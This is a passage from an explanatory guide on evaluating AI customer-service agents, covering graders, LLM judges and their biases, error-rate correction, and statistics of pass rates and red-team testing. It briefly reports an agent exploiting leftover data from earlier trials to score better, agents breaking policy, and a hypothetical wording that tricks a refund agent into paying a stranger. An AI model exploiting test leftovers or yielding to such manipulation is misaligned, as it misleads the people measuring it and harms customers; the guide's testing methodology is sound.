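The specification mostly sets criteria for results. The agent can search the help pages before or after opening the order, because either sequence can end in a correct refund, but an identity check must come before the payment.

Grading only the result would miss breaches of procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline conversations in which GPT-5 had received full marks but a language model had flagged a breach. On review, 30 contained real breaches, including offers of compensation that the policy didn't allow.

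Grading every step turns up many trivial violations. In 128 of 140 conversations in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a Claude model broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, though customers probably wouldn't mind this.

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) defend checks on individual steps because a failed check, unlike a low overall score, shows what went wrong. One of their tests fails an agent if it answers a question about today's weather without searching the web. They recommend strict checks where there is one right way to do something, and looser checks on the outcome where there are several. In practice, this is close to Anthropic's advice.

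Partial credit helps show where an agent goes wrong. An agent that understands the complaint and verifies the customer but fails to pay is closer to working than one that fails at the greeting, and Anthropic wants scores to reflect that. DoorDash records a separate pass or fail for each quality. In one simulated conversation about missing food, its bot passed on empathy and identifying the issue but failed on following policy and avoiding repetition.

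El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, also prefer pass or fail to marks out of five, because people disagree about what separates a three from a four. For the release decision, the shop should count the kettle task as passed only if every required check passes, because otherwise an agent that was polite but never issued the refund could score 80%.

### Running the trials

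The evaluation harness takes the task and a version of the agent and produces transcripts, final databases and scores. According to El Filali and Bedar, it sets up a clean environment for each trial, lets the agent work, inspects the results and then clears everything away.

Data left over from one trial should be cleared away before the next so that every trial starts from the same state. If the first trial leaves a $60 refund in the database, the agent in the second may see that the shop has already paid and correctly refuse to pay again. The grader will then record a failure. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of its internal evals, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials.

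The chatbot must not access the real payment system during tests. DoorDash marks every simulated conversation so that refund requests go to a stand-in service, which applies rules the tester has set for cases such as suspected fraud. Otherwise, the chatbot runs the same logic as in production.

El Filali and Bedar call some faults "silent bugs", because they change scores without producing an error message. The refund agent could suffer from several:

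- A model has a limit on how much text it can take in. If the policy and conversation exceed it, some servers drop the end of the text without warning. The agent then never sees the customer's request for a card refund.
- Models learn to expect instructions and users' messages in a particular format. If the harness presents the shop's policy as something the customer typed, the agent may give it less weight.
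- The harness may use a different randomness setting from the live product, so the shop is testing an agent that no customer will meet.
- If the shop tests two versions on different chips, rounding differences can make their scores harder to compare.

El Filali and Bedar don't measure how common these bugs are, and they take most of their longer list of 13 causes of misleading scores from Anthropic's guide. But Anthropic measured the effect of the environment in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* by running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench with six different limits on computing resources. Infrastructure problems caused 5.8% of attempts to fail under the strictest limits but only 0.5% without limits, and the score rose by six percentage points. Some of the extra memory only prevented crashes, but the most generous settings also let the agent use methods that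 needed more resources than the stricter limits allowed. A refund agent needs little memory, but an order lookup that times out could similarly distort its score.

The simulated customer can make mistakes too. If the shop's customer forgets to mention her card, the trial won't test what it was meant to. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these benchmarks to Southeast Asian languages, separately labels simulated customers that help the agent by revealing too much and those that hinder it with wrong information.

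DoorDash compared its simulation with live traffic. The chatbot handed 46% of 302 simulated conversations about order status to a human, compared with 44% of 175 real ones. The simulation took five minutes, while the real conversations took seven hours. The similar escalation rates are encouraging, but the bot could have escalated different kinds of cases in the simulation than in live traffic.

### Comparing the new version with the old

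A developer at the shop now adds a line to the prompt: "Always refund to the payment method the customer asks for." The harness runs the old and new versions on the same 40 tasks, five times each, under the same conditions. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle refund to card | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gift card customer wants cash | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All 40 tasks | 168 of 200 | 176 of 200 |

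The total has improved, but the agent now breaks the gift card policy every time, so the comparison should list the tasks that got worse as well as the totals. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a tool that matches two runs task by task and, for longer conversations, finds the first turn where they diverge. Somebody then reads those transcripts to learn whether the agent or the grader was wrong. Fixing faulty graders and tasks and using a less restrictive agent harness once more than doubled a Claude model's score on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A small difference may also be due to chance, and the number of trials limits what the shop can conclude.

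If the developer changes ordinary code instead, replaying the original conversation is cheaper. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that runs new code at chosen points in a recorded failure and supplies everything else from the recording. The shop could replay the kettle conversation to check whether a new safeguard blocks the store credit, without calling the model. The tool's test set contained only six failures. A recording can't show how the model will respond to a new prompt, so a prompt change needs fresh trials.

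### From results to a release

The scores, the list of tasks that got worse and the transcripts then go to the release gate, which lets the version through or stops it. The shop's rule might require five passes out of five on the kettle task, no failures on safety tasks and no decline elsewhere. This version fails because of the gift cards. Unless someone with the authority to accept the shortfall has already done so, the developer adds an exception to the prompt and reruns the suite, and the revised version passes.

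DoorDash sets higher thresholds when more is at stake. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, mention 99.9% for some situations and lower figures for less serious ones. A version that reaches its target must also show no decline across the full suite of more than 50 evaluations before DoorDash A/B tests it with real customers. The company used this method to cut invented or mistaken statements in simulations by 90%. Warne and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to live traffic, but give no figure.

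A strict gate can also block a good version by chance. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a change because of one noisy run, and prefer to run tests in batches and watch the trend. That makes sense for tests of tone or length, but the shop might reasonably block a version whose agent pays a stranger even once.

### Running the suite after every change

After the release, the kettle task joins the regression suite, which should run automatically when someone changes the prompt, the model or a tool. The triggers in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also include changes to the search ranking and major updates to the documents that the product draws on, such as a new refund policy for the shop.

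Frequent runs can get expensive, so the builders of OpenHands, an open-source kit for coding agents, use three tiers of tests. According to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), every code change triggers tests that replace the model with canned replies and finish within seconds. Tests with real models run daily, and on request for proposed changes. Each run costs $0.50 to $3. Full benchmarks cost $100 to $1,000 and take hours, so they run only on demand.

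Running only the tests that a change affects would be cheaper still, but those tests are hard to identify when the change is to a prompt, because one sentence in a prompt can affect any conversation. With ordinary software, programmers can often trace which tests use the altered code. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses past results to estimate an agent's full score from a subset of the tests. The study didn't measure how well a subset catches regressions or supports release decisions, so the shop should use a subset for quick feedback and run the whole suite before a release.

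A narrow set of evals can miss a regression, as happened at Anthropic in April 2026. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it had added a line to its coding agent's prompt to limit the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing and the evals it had chosen showed no regression, so it released the change on April 16. While investigating user complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the line on April 20 and promised to run a broad suite of evals for every future change to that prompt.

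Another bug from the same period made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It got through code review, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. More tests of the usual kind wouldn't necessarily have caught it, because a test suite whose conversations all finish in five minutes can't trigger it.

### How suites age

As an agent improves, it can saturate a test suite, which means it passes so many of the tests that its score has almost no room to rise. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 and had to build harder tests, because Qodo's short coding tests didn't measure the model's gains on longer work.

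*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 public and private benchmarks. It counted a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores were too close to tell apart and near the highest level reached. Nearly half met this definition, and older benchmarks were more likely to. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer before saturating. Keeping the test questions secret made little difference, but this finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

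Tasks also go out of date, so someone has to be responsible for the suite and notice when this happens. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had broken because the websites had changed. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 7, the kettle customer on day nine no longer qualifies for a refund, and every agent that follows the new policy will fail the old task.

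Upkeep of Terminal-Bench for version 4.0 involved removing eight tasks and fixing 19. The maintainers dropped two of the eight because every current model they considered had solved them in all five attempts. Such tasks don't help to rank models, which is Terminal-Bench's purpose, but the shop should keep its kettle task as a regression test even if every model solves it every time.

The maintainers also use version numbers to show which old results are still usable. If the tasks or the agent's environment change, they have to run the trials again. If only a grader changes, they can regrade the stored attempts, and if they only correct the documentation, the old scores remain valid. The shop's new refund period would require new trials, but if a grader had been rejecting "$60" because it expected "$60.00", the shop could fix the grader and rescore last month's transcripts.

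## Can one AI model grade another?

In the kettle test, a language model grades the agent's wording, a role known as LLM judge. The practice goes back to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts on which is better. A judge can be very useful, provided somebody has measured how often it is wrong and in which direction.

### How a judge works

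The evaluation harness sends the judge the transcript, the refund policy and a rubric (a list of what to look for). The judge returns a short explanation and a verdict.

The kettle judge grades one conversation at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two replies to the same complaint, perhaps from the old and new versions of the agent, and picks the better one. This suits qualities such as tone, which people find easier to compare than to score. But the comparison shows only which reply is better, and both may still be rude.

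The shop can also give the judge a reference answer, such as "$60 to her card within five working days". The judge then only has to check whether the agent's message matches it. Without a reference, the judge must work out the right answer from the policy, and it may misread the same clause the agent did.

Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality. The shop would ask about policy in one call and empathy in another, so a warm apology is less likely to raise the accuracy score. If a judge returns "unknown", a person should read the conversation, because counting it as a pass or a fail would distort the score.

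Product teams rely on AI judges because code can't assess an explanation and people don't have time to read every conversation. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed 10.8 minutes per run. At that rate, checking 10,000 conversations a month would take 1,800 hours. Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading to judges that apply its product team's criteria, with periodic checks by people.

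### What sways a judge

AI judges respond to things unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarize 200 Guardian science articles. Four judges then compared the summaries in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the result for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article. The summaries were very similar and nearly equal in length, so position may have acted as a tiebreaker. Disagreement between orders fell by 44% to 65% when judges could answer "equal" and had to assess each criterion before deciding.

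Some recent models do much better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. But a judge that is steady on one task may not be on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that Claude Haiku 4.5's share of wins for the first answer was only four percentage points away from 50%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of two news summaries affected the same model's verdict in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second.

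Asking the judge the same question again doesn't expose this kind of bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when asked again, yet it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, at 19 points.

The evidence on length is more mixed. In Zarei and colleagues' first round, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although it was only about 14 words longer on average. After they held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, since a longer summary can contain more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of content by adding padding to some answers and cutting useful content from others. Three of its five judges favoured padding, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means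 no preference. Claude leaned slightly against it, at −0.12. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they used a single rubric and warn against generalizing from it.

A judge may also prefer its own writing, which is a problem if the shop's agent and judge run on the same model. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own text may actually be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *UDA* suggests that the bias may come from a model's training data and architecture.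 If so, a judge could also favour related models, and a judge from a different supplier would be safer.

One cheaper kind of judge is a typed decision model, usually a language model that a company has retrained to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them, which were 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models and more consistent when asked the same thing twice. But all eight changed verdicts when the answers being compared swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as sad or angry, cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

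The kettle judge grades only one conversation at a time, so there is no order to swap. The shop can still use the rest of the method by taking replies the judge has already graded, padding them or making them gushingly cheerful without changing the facts, and checking whether the verdicts change.

### Measuring a judge's mistakes

Tests like these show whether a judge is stable, but to find out whether its grades are correct, the shop needs to compare them with grades from people who know the refund policy.

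Suppose the shop's support staff label a few hundred conversations as good or bad on one rubric question. The shop should split the conversations into three groups. It can put a few from the first group into the judge's prompt as examples, then revise the prompt until the judge's verdicts on the second group mostly match the staff's labels. The third group should be used only to measure error rates once the prompt is final. Error rates measured on the first two groups would be too low, because the shop has already fitted the prompt to them.

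Two numbers describe the mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good conversations that the judge passes, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad ones that it fails. Many teams report only raw agreement, the share of all verdicts that match the human label. When failures are rare, that number says very little. The table shows two invented judges on 100 conversations, of which 90 are good and 10 bad:

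| | Judge that passes everything | Judge that catches half the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Good conversations passed | 90 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Bad conversations failed | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.55 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says "pass":

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

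For the second judge, staff pass 90% of conversations and the judge passes 93%. By chance, both would pass 0.90 × 0.93 = 83.7% and both would fail 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.7%, so they would agree on 84.4%. They actually agree on 93%, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844), or about 0.55. The first judge correctly gets a kappa of zero.

Real judges have resembled the first one. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most had a TPR above 96% but a TNR below 25%. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad feedback, 53.5%, but also had the lowest TPR, 83.8%. These models are old, and newer ones may be less prone to approving bad work.

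Kappa has limits too, because it doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, which matters a great deal when the errors are refunds. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human verdicts on MT-Bench 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance. But the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, so ties probably explain part of the gap. Their more useful finding for a shop choosing a judge is that a model's rank can change sharply between benchmarks, which makes a leaderboard of judges a poor substitute for the shop's own labels. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers.

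Even a judge that detects failures is no use if nobody has connected it to a decision. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent, which takes food and drink orders. In 100 simulated conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic release gate flagged none. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Most of these notes described mishandled order confirmations or shopping carts, but the rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, so the judge filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". This made little difference, because the company had never connected the judge's scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a hard-coded rule.

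The judge also missed some problems, mostly ones that developed over several messages. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order. Grading the final reply requires knowing whether the cart contains dairy, so the shop's judge should have the whole conversation and the results of the tool calls.

### Correcting the pass rate

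If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true pass rate from the one the judge reports. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

The judge passes some conversations because they are good and others because it misses what is wrong with them:

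observed pass rate = true pass rate × TPR + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of new conversations, with a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.50. The true pass rate is (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.48, or about 83%. In 1,000 conversations, 833 are good and the judge passes 817 of them. It also passes 83 of the 167 bad ones, which makes 900. So the agent fails about 17% of the time, but the judge rejects only 10% of its conversations. This judge would overstate the pass rate of any agent whose true pass rate was below about 96%. Above that, it would understate the rate, because it would reject more good conversations than it passed bad ones.

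*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its divisor, TPR + TNR − 1, is small. With a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, the divisor is 0.21, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate. If the divisor is zero, the judge does no better than chance and the correction is undefined.

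Having too few labelled failures causes a similar problem. If the shop had estimated the TNR of 0.50 from only 20 bad conversations, the real value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70, and the corrected pass rate anywhere from 71% to 88%. The shop should collect extra failures to label, which the formula allows because the labelled set doesn't need the same mix of good and bad conversations as the new set.

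The correction doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. If the observed pass rate is 100%, the corrected rate is 100% or more, whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues had this problem, since their judge flagged none of the 23 defects.

The correction also assumes that the error rates carry over to the new cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of comments from scientific reviews, then used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. That works only if the 164 pairs are representative of the rest. The shop would have to measure the error rates again if its agent began to fail in a new way that was harder to spot.

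Since all this requires human labels, the shop could skip the judge and estimate the pass rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when that is the better choice. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to improve on using the same number of human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, the shop's judge, with its TNR of 0.50, is not accurate enough. For a single overall figure, the shop should have people grade a random sample of conversations. The judge is still useful for checking every change to the prompt, when nobody has time to label a fresh sample, and for finding conversations that people should read.

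### When the people disagree or change their minds

People disagree when they label the same item, though this section has so far treated the human label as the truth. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three sets of ratings from software engineering. In one set, six people scored 400 messages that programmers had written to describe their changes to code. All six gave the same score to only 21% of the messages when rating how well each explained the reason for the change. Studies of AI judges usually take the median of such scores and treat it as the right answer.

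A fairer test compares the judge with a person in the same position. He and colleagues measured how well each human rater matched the median of the others, then compared the judge's result with that. The best judge from each of the three original studies did worse than the human raters overall. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges did not consistently improve the results. Part of a judge's apparent advantage over people on some disputed items came from how the items were selected. If researchers select items because the raters disagreed, those raters are bound to score badly on them, and an outsider looks good by comparison. In one of the sets, a human put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage.

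People sometimes disagree about a label because one of them missed something. Two people independently checked 80 conversations with Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent and agreed on 72, for a kappa of 0.61. In seven of the other eight, one of them had missed a real defect. The shop should have two people label the test set separately and then discuss the differences. If they still disagree about whether "you'll see it soon" tells a customer when her money will arrive, the rubric needs a clearer rule.

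People also change their standards as they grade, because grading outputs is how they work out the criteria they need. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build graders for a model that picked out names from tweets, and called this change *criteria drift*. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Some added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. For example, two participants first failed any output containing an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns.

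Later work has questioned whether this is always progress. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and discusses whether people were discovering what they wanted or just reacting to the outputs in front of them. The two participants who relaxed their rule may have made a sensible correction, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept missing it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) accepts that criteria come from examples and describes a tool that derives scoring rules by comparing outputs that people scored differently.

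Drift also makes old and new scores hard to compare. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected ratings of research ideas in two waves and included a control idea in both. If a person's rating of the control idea rose, the researchers subtracted the rise from that person's later ratings of the AI's ideas. A shop could do something similar by mixing a few old conversations into each new batch. If the staff now fail conversations they passed in January, the standard has changed, and the shop should relabel the test set before it blames the agent for lower scores.

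### Is it circular?

The obvious objection to having one language model check another is that the check proves nothing. Shankar and colleagues write that such graders inherit the problems of the models they grade, and van der Maden and colleagues mention "recursive validation problems", since somebody must then validate the grader. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a chain of models grading models can become internally consistent while drifting from human judgement, for example by rewarding fluency over accuracy.

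The objection holds for AI judges that have been checked only by other AI judges. Jain and colleagues tried a majority vote of their 14 models, and it caught 19.2% of the bad feedback, because the models tended to miss the same errors. Rejecting feedback when at least four models marked it as bad raised this to 30.9%, but the researchers needed human labels to find the right threshold.

The objection to using one model to grade another is much weaker if people have tested the judge. The judge doesn't have to be wiser than the agent, but the shop needs to know how often the judge errs on the kind of conversation it will grade. The judge can also have an easier job than the agent, because the shop can show it the reference answer and the final state of the database.

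Those error rates can still change, and using the judge can change them. If developers keep revising the agent until its conversations pass the judge, they will fix the failures the judge catches and leave the ones it misses. The judge's TNR on the remaining failures will then be lower than the shop measured, even though the judge hasn't changed. To notice this, people have to keep labelling new conversations, including many that the judge has passed.

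## How much can a test score prove statistically?

Even if every grade is correct, a pass rate comes from a limited number of tasks, and another set of equally good tasks would have given a somewhat different score. Suppose the shop's agent passes 170 of 200 tasks, or 85%. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a pass rate (p) of 0.85 and 200 tasks (n), the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pass rate, from about 80% to 90%. Across many such suites, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

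Now a new version passes 88% of a different set of 200 tasks. The standard errors of the two scores combine to 3.4 points, so the improvement is 3 points, give or take 6.7, and the new version could easily be worse than the old one.

The "true rate" here is the rate over all the tasks the shop might have written. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls this generalized accuracy and calls performance on the particular tasks in the set benchmark accuracy. A shop usually cares about generalized accuracy, because future customers won't repeat its 200 test cases word for word.

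The formula is unreliable for small suites. If an agent passes all 20 of 20 tasks, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evals with known true pass rates. With 100 questions, the formula's intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which is built for pass/fail data, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. For 20 out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%.

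None of these intervals accounts for the grader's errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, once variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt was included.

### Comparing versions on the same tasks

Some tasks are hard for every version, and if one version happens to get more of them, the comparison is unfair. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises testers to give both versions the same tasks and analyse the differences task by task. The tasks on which both versions pass or both fail then add nothing to the measured difference. For one trial per task, the standard error of the difference is:

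√((d − D²) / n)

Here d is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree and D is the difference in their pass rates. The table shows three ways the shop's agent could go from 85% to 88%:

| Test | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets of 200 | unknown | unknown | −3.7 to +9.7 |
| Same 200 tasks | 10 | 4 | −0.6 to +6.6 |
| Same 200 tasks | 6 | 0 | +0.6 to +5.4 |

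Six changes is a small sample for this formula, but a simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. If each change were equally likely to be a fix or a breakage, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six would be fixes or all six would be breakages.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the benefit of testing two models on the same questions, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many evals, the standard error of the difference between the two scores was about the same as that of one model's score. It would be about 40% larger if each model had a separate test set. Two versions of the same agent usually behave more alike than two different models, so the shop can expect a larger benefit.

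### Repeated trials and related tasks

In the earlier comparison of two prompts, the shop ran each version on 40 tasks, five times per task. Those 200 trials per version provide less information than one trial on each of 200 different tasks would. If the agent always did the same thing on a given task, the shop would have only 40 observations, and the margin on the old version's 84% pass rate would be about 11 points instead of 5. The shop should average the five trials for each task and calculate the standard error from the 40 averages.

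Repeating trials still helps because it reduces the error that comes from the agent's randomness. In one of Miller's examples, where tasks range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. More trials can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

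The gain can be larger when the shop compares versions on the same tasks. Wang calculated the smallest statistically significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. It was 11 points with unpaired scores, 8 with paired scores, and 2 to 4 with paired scores averaged over many trials.

Miller advises against trying to reduce the error by turning down the model's randomness setting, because this changes the agent being tested and can make the error worse. An agent that passes a task 60% of the time may start to pass it every time, and one that passes 40% of the time may never pass it. In one of Miller's examples, turning down the setting triples the variance that more trials can't remove.

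Related tasks cause the same problem as repeated trials. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error.

The shop would have this problem if it made its 200 tasks by having a language model reword 20 real complaints ten times each. A rough correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With a correlation of 0.1, the 200 tasks count as about 105 independent ones, and with 0.5, only about 36. When there are few groups, even the corrected standard errors tend to be too small. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable intervals.

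### How many tasks are enough?

The shop can estimate the number of tasks before it writes them. It first chooses the smallest change worth detecting, δ. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, Miller's formula comes to:

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the versions on a single task. With one trial each, it equals d − D² from the formula above. If the versions disagree on 7% of tasks, detecting a 3-point improvement takes about 600 tasks. A 10-point improvement with 14% disagreement takes about 100, and a 30-point improvement with 40% disagreement takes fewer than 30. This fits Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks.

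In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new evals should contain at least 1,000. But the example leaves out the randomness in the models' answers. If the answers are as random as in another of Miller's examples, the formula gives about 3,900 questions with one trial per question, or 1,260 with ten. Few product teams will write that many tasks. A team with 100 tasks can still use them to find large regressions, but not to confirm a two-point gain.

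### At least one success, or every time

A coding assistant can write ten versions of a function, run the programmer's tests on each and keep one that passes. A refund agent has to get the refund right at the first attempt, for every customer. Two measures cover these cases. *pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in k trials, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

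pass^k = p^k

With a 75% success rate per trial, pass^3 is 42%, as in the first kettle example, and pass@3 is 98%. At the same rate, pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is below 6%.

A high pass@k is useful to customers only if something can pick out the successful attempt, as the programmer's tests do. Pass@k is also a sensible measure of dangerous abilities, since an attacker can keep trying. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that allowed 30 attempts at each challenge and a Gemini report that allowed between 5 and 30, so neither score can be read as a success rate per attempt.

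The formulas apply to one task at a time. An agent that always passes three-quarters of its tasks and always fails the rest also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is 75%, not 42%. The shop should therefore calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. If the agent passed the kettle task in four of five trials, four of the ten possible groups of three trials contain no failure, so the estimated pass^3 for that task is 40%.

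### When the test finds no failures

Suppose the shop runs 300 ordinary refund conversations and the agent never pays the wrong person. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent conversations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore evidence against a rate above 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just below that. In general, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

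At a million conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The tester would need about three million trials with no detected failures to lower the upper bound to one failure a day. If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles.

Any failure during the test raises the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI controllers trained by trial and error, lists how many trials it takes to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The number is 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The shop should choose the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good weakens the guarantee.

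Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often an unsafe model would get a clean result. The smallest set in the table is the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and the middle one is the size of the largest suite Kaur examined:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
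| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

An AdvBench run with no failures is therefore good evidence that failures occur in fewer than 1% of such requests, but almost no evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000. Kaur argues that for very rare, catastrophic failures, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. That seems right when each trial is a random draw, though skilled attackers can find rare failures in fewer tries than random sampling would take.

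### When users search for weaknesses

The 3/n bound assumes that test cases are independent and drawn in the same way as real conversations. Kaur points out that without some link between test cases and real conversations, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

People who look for weaknesses break this assumption on purpose. Suppose one wording in 10,000 persuades the shop's agent to refund a stranger. A random test of 300 wordings has a 97% chance of missing it. But a fraudster who finds that wording will use it every time, and may post it online.

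A tester can search in the same way, but must then count trials differently. An expert who tries a hundred attacks, each adapted to the agent's last reply, has run one trial, because the attempts depend on one another. Kaur calls this a campaign. How strongly a failed campaign suggests safety depends on how often it would have succeeded against an unsafe agent and against an acceptably safe one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model failed on 0.1% of a fixed benchmark's prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts in a row without a failure to shift the odds as far. All these rates are invented. To measure the success rate against an unsafe agent, the tester needs an agent known to have the weakness. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but hardly ever report how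 often their attacks succeed on them.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

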